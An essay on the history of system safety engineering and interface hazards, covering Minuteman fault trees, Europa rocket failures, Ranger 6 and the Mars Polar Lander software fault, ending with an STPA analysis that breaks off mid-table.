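The preliminary analysis comes first because designers make most safety-related decisions in the early phases. Leveson, citing a 1980 textbook, puts the share at 70 to 90 per cent. Engineers rarely have failure rates at that point, but she thinks rough judgements of likelihood are usually good enough.

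A supplier can complete the subsystem analysis using its own drawings, but the system analysis requires drawings from every supplier and someone with the authority to request them. In MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition, the system-level task is to find hazards that earlier analyses did not identify, both at subsystem interfaces and in the integrated design, including software.

However, a contract can cite the standard without ordering that task. When a contract names no specific task, only Sections 3 and 4 (definitions and general requirements) are mandatory, according to the scope statement reproduced in Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. Contractors must still identify hazards, but they don't have to produce a separate analysis of the whole system.

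### Who did what on Minuteman

Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963 and 1964, is the clearest evidence of how the duty worked. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that can produce it. The Minuteman contract required Boeing to use fault trees to estimate the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and a faulty launch. An inadvertent launch was an unwanted ignition of the first stage at an operational site. A faulty launch was an authorised launch that delivered an armed warhead outside the intended area.

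Seven companies took part: Aerojet, Autonetics, Avco, Boeing, Hercules, Sylvania and Thiokol. Each had to analyse the equipment it supplied and send the results, with supporting failure data, to Boeing, the integrating contractor. Boeing also had to prepare the analysis of the complete weapon system, check that the other companies' trees were compatible, and "coordinate interface problems in the analyses".

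Representatives met on the third Tuesday of most months, and had to know the fault tree work well enough to commit their companies to a date for each outstanding item. Boeing kept the list of these items and delivered an updated analysis every quarter to the Ballistic Systems Division and to Space Technology Laboratories, the successor to Ramo-Wooldridge's missile group. Each request for data had an owner and a deadline, whereas Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers had often relied on persuasion that left no written record.

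Companies had to take part even if some of their material was commercially secret. A supplier could mark material as proprietary and send it as a separate attachment. Boeing then had to remove it from the published reports, but the people combining the trees could still see it.

Boeing could tell the other companies what analysis it needed from them, but the plan gave it no power to order changes to their equipment. Any contractor could recommend a change, discuss it with the others and submit it to the Ballistic Systems Division, which made the decision. Boeing also supplied part of the system, so it was checking its own work as well as that of the other contractors.

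Minuteman also had safety rules of a different kind. The *WS-133A Tactical Base Safety Standards* (1962) gave directions to every contractor and agency equipping the missile bases. Anyone who found an unforeseen hazard was to tell a supervisor, the site's Air Force safety officer or Boeing's safety engineer, who had to make sure it was corrected. The rules covered hard hats, ladders, seat belts, welding and insect control, and included checklists for moving and installing missiles. A section called "Interface Surveillance" only identified the construction safety rules that applied to Boeing's interface engineers. In the June 1962 revision, the chapter for the overall programme plan still read "to be added".

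These rules created named safety roles with the authority to get problems corrected. They protected people from known dangers at a work site but, unlike the fault tree programme, did not require anyone to trace how a fault in one company's electronics might affect another's.

The same approach appeared in other programmes. A guide to responsibilities on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a planned military space station, released by the National Reconnaissance Office, NRO (2015), made one contractor responsible for all interface analysis of the nonmetallic materials that other contractors installed in the laboratory module. The subject was narrow, but the contractor could not assume that another company was doing the analysis.

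### How a fault tree works

Ericson (1999) credits the method to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who developed it around 1961 to evaluate Minuteman's launch control system. Dave Haasl at Boeing recognised its wider value in 1963, and Boeing then applied it to the entire missile system. Boeing's plan reprints parts of the Bell study, dated 15 September 1962.

The analyst starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down, asking what could cause each event. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the two main kinds of junction: an OR gate, where any one input is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate, where all the inputs must be present.

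The Bell engineers explained this with a domestic hot-water tank. The tank ruptures if its relief valve fails and something also keeps heating the water. The heating continues if the temperature sensor does not signal the controller, if the controller does not act on the gas valve, or if the gas valve does not close. With A for the relief valve and B, C and D for the other three faults, the condition for a rupture is

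F = A × (B + C + D)

This is Boolean algebra, in which the multiplication sign means "and" and the plus sign means "or". If the faults are independent and unlikely, the probability of a rupture is roughly the probability of A multiplied by the sum of the probabilities of the other three.

The order of events matters too. If the heating control fails while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement and warns the owner, but there is no warning if the valve has already failed. The Bell engineers calculated the effect of detecting one of two faults that are dangerous only together. If an alarm reveals one fault immediately and the crew repair it at once, but they cannot detect the other, the probability of the two coexisting falls by about half, because only one of the two possible sequences remains dangerous. If the crew instead check one device halfway through the period, the probability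 falls by 25 per cent, and with nine evenly spaced checks it falls by 45 per cent. It makes almost no difference whether they check the more reliable device or the less reliable one.

The missile's tree was much larger. It had three main branches, for the programmer that ran the launch sequence, the equipment that processed launch commands, and a launch enable system that could arm a safety switch. For example, in one small part of the tree, a signal could reach the first-stage ignitor only if a driver circuit fired and there was a path past the launch enable switch. That path could form if the switch moved to its launch position or if there was a short circuit in a test load, a part included for testing.

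Designers had added the launch enable system to reduce the risk of an inadvertent launch and to let crews control missiles individually. They also did not want an enemy to disable a squadron by cutting its signals, so they made the system "fail-arm", meaning that many faults would arm the safety switch. This branch of the fault tree therefore consisted mostly of OR gates. The designers had accepted a less effective safeguard to make the missiles more likely to work in a war.

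### Two signals and a shared cable

A simplified example shows why a complete tree needs somebody who can see every subsystem. Suppose a missile launches only when it has received two signals, and different companies build the equipment that sends them. Over some period, each company's equipment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false signal, which then persists. If the two faults are independent, the probability of both is

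0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Now suppose that both signals travel through one cable, and that a cable fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 produces both. Let A and B be the faults in the two companies' equipment and C the cable fault. A launch requires (A or C) and (B or C). Since C satisfies both conditions by itself, the expression simplifies:

(A + C) × (B + C) = AB + C

The probability is now about 0.000001 + 0.0001, or 0.000101, which is roughly a hundred times the original figure.

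| How the analysts treat the cable | Calculation | Probability of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| They leave it out | 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Each company includes it, and somebody multiplies their results | 0.0011 × 0.0011 | 0.00000121 |
| One analyst recognises it as the same event in both trees | (0.001 × 0.001) + 0.0001 | 0.000101 |

In the second row, both companies have found the cable fault and entered the right probability. Multiplying their totals still understates the danger by a factor of more than 80, because it treats this one fault as two independent events.

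Boeing's plan covers this error in detail. When branches share a common cause, combining them directly overstates the risk or leaves it unchanged at an OR gate, and always understates it at an AND gate. The analyst can avoid the error by simplifying the Boolean expression before putting in any numbers. A cruder method is to treat the common event as certain everywhere except in one place. In the cable example this gives 0.0011, which is about 11 times too high but errs on the safe side.

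The shared fault is also easy to dismiss. Analysts could normally ignore an input to an OR gate if it was much less likely than the others, and here the cable fault is only a tenth as likely as a fault in either company's own equipment. Boeing warned contractors not to do this if the event also appeared in another branch, but an engineer with only one of the trees can't tell which events do. The Minuteman trees had a special symbol for a link to a different main branch, and only the integrating contractor had all the branches to compare.

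Better components would hardly help, since halving both companies' false-signal rates would reduce the probability of a launch by less than 1 per cent. Running the signals through two separate cables with no common fault would bring that probability back to about one in a million.

### What the Minuteman trees left out

The fault trees did not cover every interface hazard. Boeing's plan started from "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated", and its definition of a fault excluded human intervention. The analysis therefore left out Cooper's example of a technician swapping two identical plugs, as well as many of the procedural mistakes that had contributed to the silo losses. Boeing did examine whether faulty test or maintenance equipment could leave the missile in an unsafe state, an interface problem that a study of flight hardware alone would miss.

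A hazard like the one in Mercury-Redstone 1 would have been hard to find this way. The rocket's relay and plug worked as designed, so an engineer searching for malfunctions would have had little reason to question them. The method could represent such a case, because it had a symbol for events that engineers expected to happen normally, but an analyst would have had to suspect that a combination of normal events was dangerous before drawing it.

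Contracts also limit what a study covers. Bell's contract excluded the missile's second and third stages, except for a few control units whose effects closely resembled those in the first stage.

The Bell engineers warned that people tend to trust calculated probabilities, "forgetting their shaky foundations", and that their own figures might not be accurate even to two significant digits. They valued the calculations mainly for locating the critical parts of the system. In the cable example, the AB + C structure shows that a single fault, C, can cause a launch, whatever its estimated probability.

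### Why the Air Force wanted a system-level function

Leveson attributes the change to several factors. Interface problems had gone unnoticed, missiles and silos were expensive to lose, an accident with a nuclear weapon was unacceptable, and there were no pilots to blame. Documents from the time support some of these reasons better than others.

The nuclear motive has the strongest direct evidence. The redacted Fletcher Committee report (2016) lists Air Force papers from July and August 1961. They include terms of reference for a Minuteman "flexibility and safety" study group, a directive to Boeing and others on unauthorised launch, and a study of ways to improve selective control of launches and protection against inadvertent launch. The launch enable system served the same two purposes, so it probably came out of this work. Boeing's later definition of a hazard included conditions that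 could endanger "the international relations of the United States", a phrase that would not be needed to cover ordinary industrial accidents.

The timing also favours this explanation. The 1961 papers and the 1962 specification came before the Atlas F explosions, but after the Titan I silo loss and many of the failed launches.

*The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, opens with a similar explanation. It attributes the end of fly-fix-fly to the severity of accidents in nuclear weapons and space travel, where systems "had to be first-time safe", and does not mention interfaces in that account.

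Cost is harder to separate from the other motives. Gordon, who was close to the events, remarked on costly mishaps, and his remark supports a financial motive more clearly than a concern about interfaces.

The absence of pilots probably mattered less than it first appears. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, about 500 a year, and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Missiles had no pilots to blame, but some aviation engineers had never accepted that explanation for aircraft either. They argued that safety had to be designed into an aircraft like performance or structural strength, and in 1954 C. O. Miller gave a paper with "systems safety concept" in its title. The idea therefore existed before the ICBM programmes adopted it, but heavy aircraft losses had not been enough to make it a contractual requirement.

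Interface problems seem to have shaped what the system safety function had to do more than they motivated its creation. To prevent an inadvertent launch, somebody had to follow a command through cables, decoders, switches and ignitors from several companies. If one company had built all this equipment, the Air Force would still have feared an accidental launch, but it might not have needed seven companies to send their analyses to a separate integrator. Butz writes that in the mid-1950s each major weapon already had a project office responsible for systems integration. The new requirement was to examine the integrated system for hazards.

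This evidence is biased towards launch control, where the nuclear danger was greatest, because that is what the fault trees dealt with. Engineers working on propellants or ground equipment may have thought more about the explosions and failed launches. The evidence supports a modest version of Leveson's claim, that interface problems were one reason for system safety and strongly influenced how contractors organised it.

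### What Minuteman's record can show

Boeing later claimed in a publication on fault trees that the method let designers remove or control many hazards before accidents happened, and that as a result the Air Force rated Minuteman the "safest" ICBM in its inventory. Boeing had an interest in that conclusion because it had built much of the system and was recommending the method for aircraft.

Even if the rating was deserved, Minuteman differed from the earlier missiles in too many ways for the rating to show whether hazard analysis made it safer. Its solid fuel was already inside the missile, so crews did not have to load or drain liquid oxygen, or raise a loaded missile to the surface before launching it. All five silo losses happened during such work. Atlas F would have had a better record without that work, even with no hazard analysis.

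Solid fuel also introduced new hazards. A crew could not drain a Minuteman to make it safe, and a stray electrical signal could ignite it. The base rules required workers to check for electrical storms within five miles before moving or installing a missile. The Bell study treated an explosion inside the silo as a separate class of inadvertent launch. Solid fuel replaced one set of hazards with another, so comparing accident totals does not show how well anyone controlled either set.

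The Air Force had also changed how it designed missiles. Butz considered Minuteman, unlike Atlas, a true product of systems engineering. Its engineers could learn from several years of failures in earlier missile programmes. Either advantage could have reduced interface problems even without a separate safety function.

The absence of accidental launches would be weak evidence of safety, because engineers expected them to be extremely rare. In one deliberately artificial model, the Bell study assumed that random bits flowed continuously through the launch control system. The probability of producing one particular 56-bit launch code over ten years was 5.6 in 100,000 for ten launch sites, and would be about 1 in 180 for 1,000 sites. Even if the real danger were ten times greater, the most likely number of accidental launches would still be zero.

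The analyses themselves would be better evidence. Boeing's plan reserved space in each one for recommended changes. Knowing which changes the Air Force accepted, and which of those concerned faults that no single contractor had identified, would show what the system-level work added to the contractors' own analyses.

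## The Europa rocket and its separately built stages

The European rocket Europa is a better test than Minuteman of what central responsibility for interfaces achieves. Britain, France and West Germany each built one of its three stages in the 1960s, and the rocket never put a satellite into orbit. The organisation that had to combine the stages had far less authority over the builders than the US Air Force had over its contractors.

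### Seven countries and one launcher

Europa's first stage was the British missile Blue Streak. It had much in common with Atlas because its builder, de Havilland, had worked with Convair on the structure and Rolls-Royce had acquired the rights to Rocketdyne's engine designs. The British government cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960, partly because an immobile, liquid-fuelled missile was vulnerable to surprise attack, and then looked for partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher. Krige (1993), in *The launch of ELDO*, argues that political aims determined the programme far more than technical realities did.

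*The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993) lists the shares of work that governments agreed in London in autumn 1961 for the new European Space Vehicle Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). France would build the second stage, later called Coralie, and West Germany the third, later called Astris. Italy took the test satellites, Belgium the ground guidance stations, the Netherlands the long-range radio links for flight data, and Australia the launch site at Woomera.

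The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi objected that same year. He wrote that any responsible person could see how hard it would be to match three stages and a satellite from four countries, and could foresee the disputes if they did not fit. He was not neutral, since he and his colleagues wanted an Italian space programme in partnership with NASA, but he identified the problem before anyone had built an upper stage.

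ELDO's central staff, the Secretariat, had to integrate the rocket without the power to award contracts or direct the technical work. Britain and France had promised in 1961 that every member government could freely use the technical information the programme produced, but Johnson writes that the member states gave as little access as they could to the data needed for integration. Within a year of ELDO's official start, ELDO and its member governments recognised that they had an "interface problem". They formed an Industrial Integrating Group to address it, but the group could not overcome the poor communication.

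When the Germans and Italians first connected their parts of the rocket, the connecting rings had different diameters. A mismatch like this is obvious as soon as someone tries to join the parts, but faults in timing or wiring can stay hidden until the rocket flies.

### Six flights and six failures

ELDO launched its first Blue Streak on 5 June 1964, according to ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014). Five launches up to November 1966 tested the British stage with no live stage above it, and the encyclopaedia article *Europa (rocket)* counts four of them as successes. ELDO then flew six rockets with at least two live stages, and all six failed. Johnson attributes five of these failures to interface difficulties.

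The first two, F6/1 and F6/2, flew in August and December 1967 with a live French second stage, Coralie, on top of Blue Streak. Deutsches Museum's *Europa rocket* records that the second stage malfunctioned on both flights and worked well on later ones. Galactic Journey, a site that retells the space news of the period, also attributes both losses to Coralie. On these descriptions alone, an analyst would attribute two component failures to France.

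Johnson, however, describes a failure that began at the interface between the British and French stages, when electrical sequencing at separation caused complex interactions between the two stages' electrical systems. It probably happened on one of the 1967 flights, because the French stage, Coralie, worked on the other flights.

Separation is difficult because several things must happen in the right order within a very short time. Explosive charges cut the stages apart while signals open and close fuel valves and control the pumps. In some rockets the engine's turbopump also generates electricity, so the sequencing equipment can lose power if the engine stops too early. The upper stage may then explode, collide with the stage below or fail to ignite, or the stages may not separate at all. A failure to ignite would look like a fault in the upper stage even if the lower stage had sent the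 wrong signal.

F7, on 30 November 1968, was the first flight with all three stages live. Royal Philatelic Society London's *Italy In Space* reports that the British and French stages worked but the German one cut out early. An engine that cuts out early may itself be faulty, or it may have received a shutdown signal it should not have, as the Mercury-Redstone engine did in 1960.

Johnson dates the next failure to 3 July 1969 and describes it as "yet another explosion". Coralie had worked, which suggests that the fault lay in Astris or at the boundary between the two stages, but this does not establish whether the cause was a component failure or an interface hazard.

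On F9, in June 1970, all three stages worked on the same flight for the first time. But the fairing, the cover that protects the satellite during the climb, did not come off, and the Italian test satellite could not reach orbit. This would be a component failure if the release mechanism jammed, but would point to an interface problem if the release signal never arrived.

The last flight, F11, was the only launch of an enlarged version called Europa 2. It took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 5 November 1971. According to *Europa 2*, an account by the French space agency CNES, the engines shut down at 150 seconds and the Blue Streak stage then exploded. The account gives the cause as a malfunction in the inertial measurement unit, which senses the rocket's motion.

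According to Badenoch's *Europe goes up with a bang*, the committee of inquiry concluded more broadly that the problem lay in how the parts had been joined, not in the individual parts. The British contractor Marconi had supplied the guidance, control and telemetry units and the computers that controlled the first stage, but gave no further information about them. The German team that mounted the units in Astris did not know how they worked and took no responsibility for whether they worked.

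The two accounts are compatible if the way the team installed the measurement unit made it malfunction. Johnson notes that electronic packages sometimes interfered with one another once assembled, even though designers laid out the wiring to prevent it. If the unit would also have failed on a test bench, the loss was a component failure that poor cooperation made harder to catch. Either way, equipment in the German stage seems to have destroyed the rocket while the British stage was still firing.

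| Flight | What went wrong | Who built the parts involved | Evidence for an interface fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| F6/1, August 1967 | Second stage malfunctioned | Britain (first stage), France (second) | Probable on at least one of the two 1967 flights |
| F6/2, December 1967 | Second stage malfunctioned | Britain, France | As above |
| F7, November 1968 | Third stage cut out early | West Germany; France below it | Possible |
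| F8, July 1969 | Explosion | Probably West Germany, perhaps France | Too little to judge |
| F9, June 1970 | Fairing stayed on | Launcher, fairing and Italian satellite | Possible |
| F11, November 1971 | Guidance unit malfunctioned; first stage exploded | Marconi (units), West Germany (installation) | Strong |

The flight records therefore confirm the six failures and don't contradict Johnson's count of five interface failures. But they clearly support an interface failure on only two flights, F11 and one of those in 1967. Eve Lichtgarn's review of Johnson's book gives his figure more loosely, as "a half-dozen."

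Johnson also has a thesis to defend, that American management methods deserve much of the credit for Apollo's success, and he describes ELDO as having combined "many of the worst management ideas into a single, pitiful organization". A historian with that view might well attribute a failure to an interface when an engineer would attribute it to the second stage. ESA's own histories put more weight on political bargaining and the budget.

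### Interface documents and committees

American programmes also divided their rockets among many companies, but they treated agreement on the interfaces between the parts as a separate task. An interface control document for the connecting rings would have fixed the diameter, bolt positions and permitted error before either side cut any metal. A document for stage separation would have needed to list each signal, its voltage and timing, and which stage supplied the power at each moment.

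Somebody also has to negotiate these figures. On the crewed space projects, committees with members from every contributing organisation worked out the interfaces between the spacecraft, the rocket stages, the launch complex and mission operations. The main difference from ELDO's Industrial Integrating Group was that if two American contractors could not agree, a customer that paid both of them could settle the matter.

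The same practice reached Europe through the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built scientific satellites. When ESRO began working with NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the American project manager asked in his first letter to his European counterpart that they start immediately on the interface between the European spacecraft and the American rocket. In a review of Johnson's book, NASA (2013) links ESRO's series of successful satellites to the practices ESRO borrowed from the United States.

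All six of ELDO's European members also belonged to ESRO, which makes ESRO a useful check on the idea that Europeans simply could not work together. Unlike ELDO's Secretariat in its early years, ESRO placed contracts itself, with a prime contractor leading each group of companies.

National interests still affected the choice of contractor. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency, 1958*, describe how the member states decided in 1973 who should build a communications satellite. ESRO's staff recommended one consortium and criticised its rival's project management and system engineering. The member states rejected this recommendation by six votes to three, largely to keep the rival in business. In a separate vote they gave the rival the contract, on condition that it fixed the weak points without raising its price. The choice was political, but a single contractor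 was still responsible for the whole satellite.

The comparison with ELDO is uneven, however, because a satellite is easier to divide among countries than a three-stage rocket, and ESRO's satellites flew on American launchers that already worked.

### Ranger 6

Ranger 6, an American lunar probe, shows that central control did not remove interface hazards. It hit the Moon on schedule on 2 February 1964, but its six television cameras sent no pictures. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the project for NASA. RCA designed and built the television equipment under a contract that gave JPL the right to approve and accept the work. JPL therefore had more authority over the equipment than ELDO's Secretariat had over any stage of Europa.

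A chapter from a history of the project, *Part II. The New Ranger*, describes the connector that probably caused the loss. Before launch, engineers powered and tested the cameras through a ground cable plugged into a cluster of pins on the cover around the spacecraft. At lift-off the plug pulled away, and a small door closed over the pins. One pin carried 20 volts from the television battery. Another pin, a quarter of an inch away, led to the circuit that switched the cameras on, and that circuit needed only 3 volts.

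The Atlas first stage dropped its main engines 140.008 seconds after lift-off. The television equipment came on at 140.498 seconds and stayed on for 67 seconds. The review board thought the most likely cause of the failure was an electrical arc in the camera power system during those 67 seconds, according to the encyclopaedia article *Ranger 6*.

NASA's inquiry presumed that at least two things had failed inside the television equipment. JPL and RCA disagreed, and a JPL team spent months looking for something outside the equipment that could have bridged the two pins. The team tested whether the door had warped, static electricity had built up, or a shock wave had reached the connector, but it had not found an answer when it stopped at the end of June.

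Alexander Bratenahl, a JPL physicist, carried on alone. The Atlas manufacturer, General Dynamics, had already told him that dropping the engines released 250 pounds of liquid oxygen. Enlarged film frames from Atlas launches showed bright flashes inside the white cloud, and when he telephoned again in July, he learned that 150 pounds of kerosene spilled out as well. The engine that was still burning lit the mixture, and the flash travelled forward over the rocket. The door over the pins latched but did not seal, so the hot, conducting gas could get in and connect them electrically.

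This explanation rests on evidence from timing and film. Bratenahl thought a few cheap experiments could confirm it, but his memorandum disappeared on a colleague's desk after Ranger 7 flew. If he was right, the necessary facts were already available, but in different places. General Dynamics knew what its rocket spilled, RCA knew what voltage its switch needed, and anyone who looked at the connector could have measured the gap. JPL could have asked for all three, but it had no reason to connect them until after the loss.

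An interface control document might not have helped either. It records what is supposed to cross a boundary, and this connector had done its intended job before launch. To find the hazard, someone would have had to ask what else could cross that boundary. That question is closer to the hazard analysis that military safety standards later required.

The loss led JPL to use its authority differently. It had kept three engineers at RCA's plant and now sent about 25, and both organisations had to sign every report of a television fault. In July 1964 Ranger 7 passed through the same kind of flash, and its modified television equipment was unaffected.

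### Money, inexperience and national interests

Six flights are very few. If a rocket has the same probability p of succeeding on every flight, and the flights are independent, the probability of six failures in a row is

(1 − p)⁶

If p is 0.5, this probability is about 1.6 per cent, so bad luck would be a poor explanation for the failures of a rocket that should work half the time. If p is 0.25, it is about 18 per cent. New rockets often start that badly, and Atlas failed five times in a row. ELDO first flew a live second stage in 1967 and a live third stage in 1968, and Europa 2 flew only once. An American programme with the same early record would have kept launching.

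ELDO had little money to spare. In 1966 its members had capped the programme at 626 million accounting units, the notional currency of its budget, and by 1968 Britain refused to pay for anything beyond that. According to Krige and Russo, the austerity plan that ministers adopted in November 1968 allowed two more flights from Woomera and two from Kourou. The plan's estimated cost of 592 million left less than 6 per cent for anything unexpected. Tight money may have reduced testing and certainly limited the chances to recover from a failure. It explains less about the failures of 1967, which came before the austerity plan.

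Inexperience probably mattered more for the German stage. West Germany had joined partly because a 1954 treaty barred it from building its own rockets, and it chose the third stage because the technology was advanced. A new team working on a difficult engine would have had failures even with perfect information about the stages below.

The political explanation overlaps with the interface explanation. Governments wanted to gain their neighbours' technology while protecting their own, so they had a reason to withhold the information that engineers needed at the boundaries. The boundaries were also political, because ELDO divided the rocket so that each of the larger members got a substantial piece. A single designer might have divided it to keep the connections simple.

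Lack of central authority does not fully explain the failures either. In 1966 ministers decided to give the Secretariat more control over the programme and to have it manage relations with the firms, which had been left to the member states. All six failures came after that decision. Blue Streak was already flying by 1966 and the division of work was five years old, so the reform may have come too late to change the design. It evidently had not changed how suppliers behaved by November 1971, when F11 carried Marconi's units in a German stage whose builders did not know how the units worked.

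## Mars Polar Lander and hazards without failed parts

Europa's stages came from countries that guarded their technology from one another. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had one prime contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, and one managing laboratory, JPL, but its engineers also failed to pass on what the next group needed to know. Leveson cites the lander's loss in December 1999 as an accident in which every component worked as specified. This is mostly accurate, although the software violated one of the project's written requirements.

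### An inferred cause

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Ten weeks earlier, NASA had lost its sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, after Lockheed Martin supplied navigation data in English units to a JPL team that expected metric ones. Shortly before entering the atmosphere, the lander turned its antenna away from Earth, which ended contact as planned, but it never resumed contact.

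Mars Polar Lander could not send data during its descent, because the project had decided to pay only for things that directly helped it land safely. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board accepted that this made sense for the project but not for the wider Mars programme, since it left the builders of later landers with no descent data to learn from. The board had to infer the cause of the loss from the design, the software and tests of the legs. It considered 33 possible failure modes and found seven plausible. It had little doubt that the software had shut down the engines too early.

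Two small probes that had travelled with the lander were also never heard from, which an engine shutdown on the lander cannot explain. If the lander had never separated from the cruise stage that carried all three craft, that one fault would explain all three losses. The board thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. It found that engineers had tested the separation circuits properly.

### From leg deployment to engine shutdown

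Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two touchdown readings in a row.

1. About 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute, the legs unfolded. The movement made at least one sensor briefly signal touchdown, for more than 10 milliseconds.
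2. The software was already reading the sensors. It found two touchdown readings in a row and set a stored indicator for that leg to "true".
3. The signal ended, but nothing in the code reset the indicator.
4. About a minute later the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres up, and the software began its final checks. It looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any was signalling touchdown at that moment. None was, so all three passed.
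5. The stored indicator was still true and the sensor had passed its check, so the software commanded the engines to stop.

At that point the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after falling 40 metres its speed was

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about 50 miles per hour. The fall took just over two seconds. The lander's normal touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second.

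Whether a false signal got through depended on how long it lasted. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For a signal of T milliseconds between those limits, starting at a random moment, the chance was (T − 10) ÷ 10, so a 12-millisecond signal would get through 20 per cent of the time and a 16-millisecond signal 60 per cent.

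Most of the leg tests produced signals long enough to be dangerous. Engineers also deployed the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, twice in a cold vacuum chamber. JPL recorded three signals each time, lasting 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first deployment and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. One signal in each deployment lasted more than 20 milliseconds, which would have been enough to shut down the engines.

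### The missing requirement

Under the system-level requirements, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This kept the processor's workload steady, a precaution based on trouble in earlier missions. The next sentence of the requirements prohibited the software from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later raised to 40.

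The software specification included the first instruction but not the second. Programmers may therefore have seen no need to clear the indicator at 40 metres. Testers worked from the same specification and never checked that the software ignored earlier readings. Even the original sentence did not mention false signals from the legs, although it was partly meant to protect against them.

The project came close to finding the problem several times. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but engineers reviewing the touchdown code two weeks later did not discuss the signal. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. In June 1998 a team deployed the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors responded, but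 they did not repeat the deployment.

Engineers also tested the software with a sensor that was stuck on. The software rejected the sensor, as intended, which gave them some confidence in the design. The fault appeared during a test of the 2001 lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, and the software later stopped the engines anyway. Adding one line of code to reset the indicator fixed the problem.

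The lessons in NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) include putting known transient signals into software requirements and repeating tests after correcting the equipment. Both are sensible, but people need time to do them. NASA had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which was already a cheap mission. Many of Lockheed Martin's developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and several key technical areas had only one person each. JPL's project team had only about ten people. The review board thought these conditions had led to a breakdown in communication between groups.

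### Did any part fail?

In *STPA Introduction*, slides for an MIT workshop, Thomas (2024) states that no single component failed. The legs unfolded, the sensors gave their usual brief signal, and the computer followed its instructions. Leveson likewise attributes the problem to the interaction between the leg sensors and the software logic.

JPL's board, however, repeatedly called the fault a software error. The two views differ because they judge the code against different specifications. The code met the software specification, which did not require it to ignore readings above 40 metres, but it broke the system-level requirement on which that specification was based. An engineer could reasonably call this a software failure, but following the software specification more carefully would not have saved the lander. Mercury-Redstone 1 is a slightly clearer example of an interface hazard, since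 no written requirement seems to have covered the timing of its plug.

### Safety as a property of the whole

Engineers usually deal with complexity by dividing a system into parts, studying each one and combining the results. This works well for weight, because an aircraft's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts. Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, argues that it does not work for safety, because safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and no part has it alone. She therefore thinks it is misguided to assign a safety level to software without considering its use. The lander's touchdown code would have been harmless with sensors that gave no signal while the legs unfolded.

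A simplified list of possible failures shows how separate study could miss the hazard.

| Part | Failure to consider | Protection | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchdown sensor | Gives no signal at touchdown | Either of the other legs can stop the engines | A sensor signalled too early |
| Touchdown sensor | Signals all the time | Software rejects the sensor at 40 metres | The signal ended about a minute before the check |
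| Processor | Overloads when a new task starts | Software starts reading the sensors early | Early reading picked up the false signal |
| Radar | Gives no altitude or a wrong one | Tests before launch | It worked, and the software began its final checks at 40 metres |

Each protection in the table deals with the failure next to it, but none deals with the sequence that probably destroyed the lander. Engineers had looked beyond individual parts and carried out failure modes, effects and criticality analyses (FMECAs) for the interfaces and for the system as a whole. But an FMECA starts from a way that something can fail and traces the consequences, so it did not lead the analysts to consider a sensor that behaved as usual.

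Examining the connections two at a time might also have missed the hazard. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists pairwise interaction among the assumptions behind traditional analysis. The effect of the leg movement on the sensors was known and did no damage by itself. The software handled a stuck sensor correctly, and the radar started the final checks at the right height. An analyst could see the danger only by considering the leg movement, the early readings, the stored indicator and the 40-metre check together.

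Using three sensors improved the chance of detecting a real touchdown, but it also made a false shutdown more likely, because a false signal from any one of them could cause it. Suppose the signals lasted 12, 12 and 16 milliseconds and their timing was independent. The chance that none of them produced two readings would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 26 per cent, which leaves a 74 per cent chance of losing the lander. With only the 16-millisecond sensor, the chance of loss would have been 60 per cent.

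Similar problems occur in much simpler systems. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted an anti-theft device to its cars. The device disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as happens on a ferry. When the ferries arrived, the rental cars could not drive off, and service stopped until tow trucks removed them.

### STPA, applied to the shutdown command

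System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on this view of accidents. It treats safety as a control problem, and analysts use it to look for commands that could be dangerous, whether or not a part has failed. Thomas applies its basic control loop to the lander. The fuller analysis below follows his four steps.

The analysts first decide which losses to prevent, in this case the loss of the lander and its mission. They then identify the hazards that could lead to that loss, such as the lander descending too fast near the ground. From each hazard they derive a safety constraint, a rule that the design must enforce. In this case, the engines must keep the descent speed within limits until touchdown.

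In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows the system's controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. VTT, the Finnish research centre, describes this structure as a hierarchy, with the elements that have more authority nearer the top. For the landing, the computer commands the engines and receives feedback from the leg sensors and the radar. The computer also stores information about the lander's state, which STPA calls a process model. The touchdown indicator was part of that model.

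**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways.

| Type | Engine shutdown command | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
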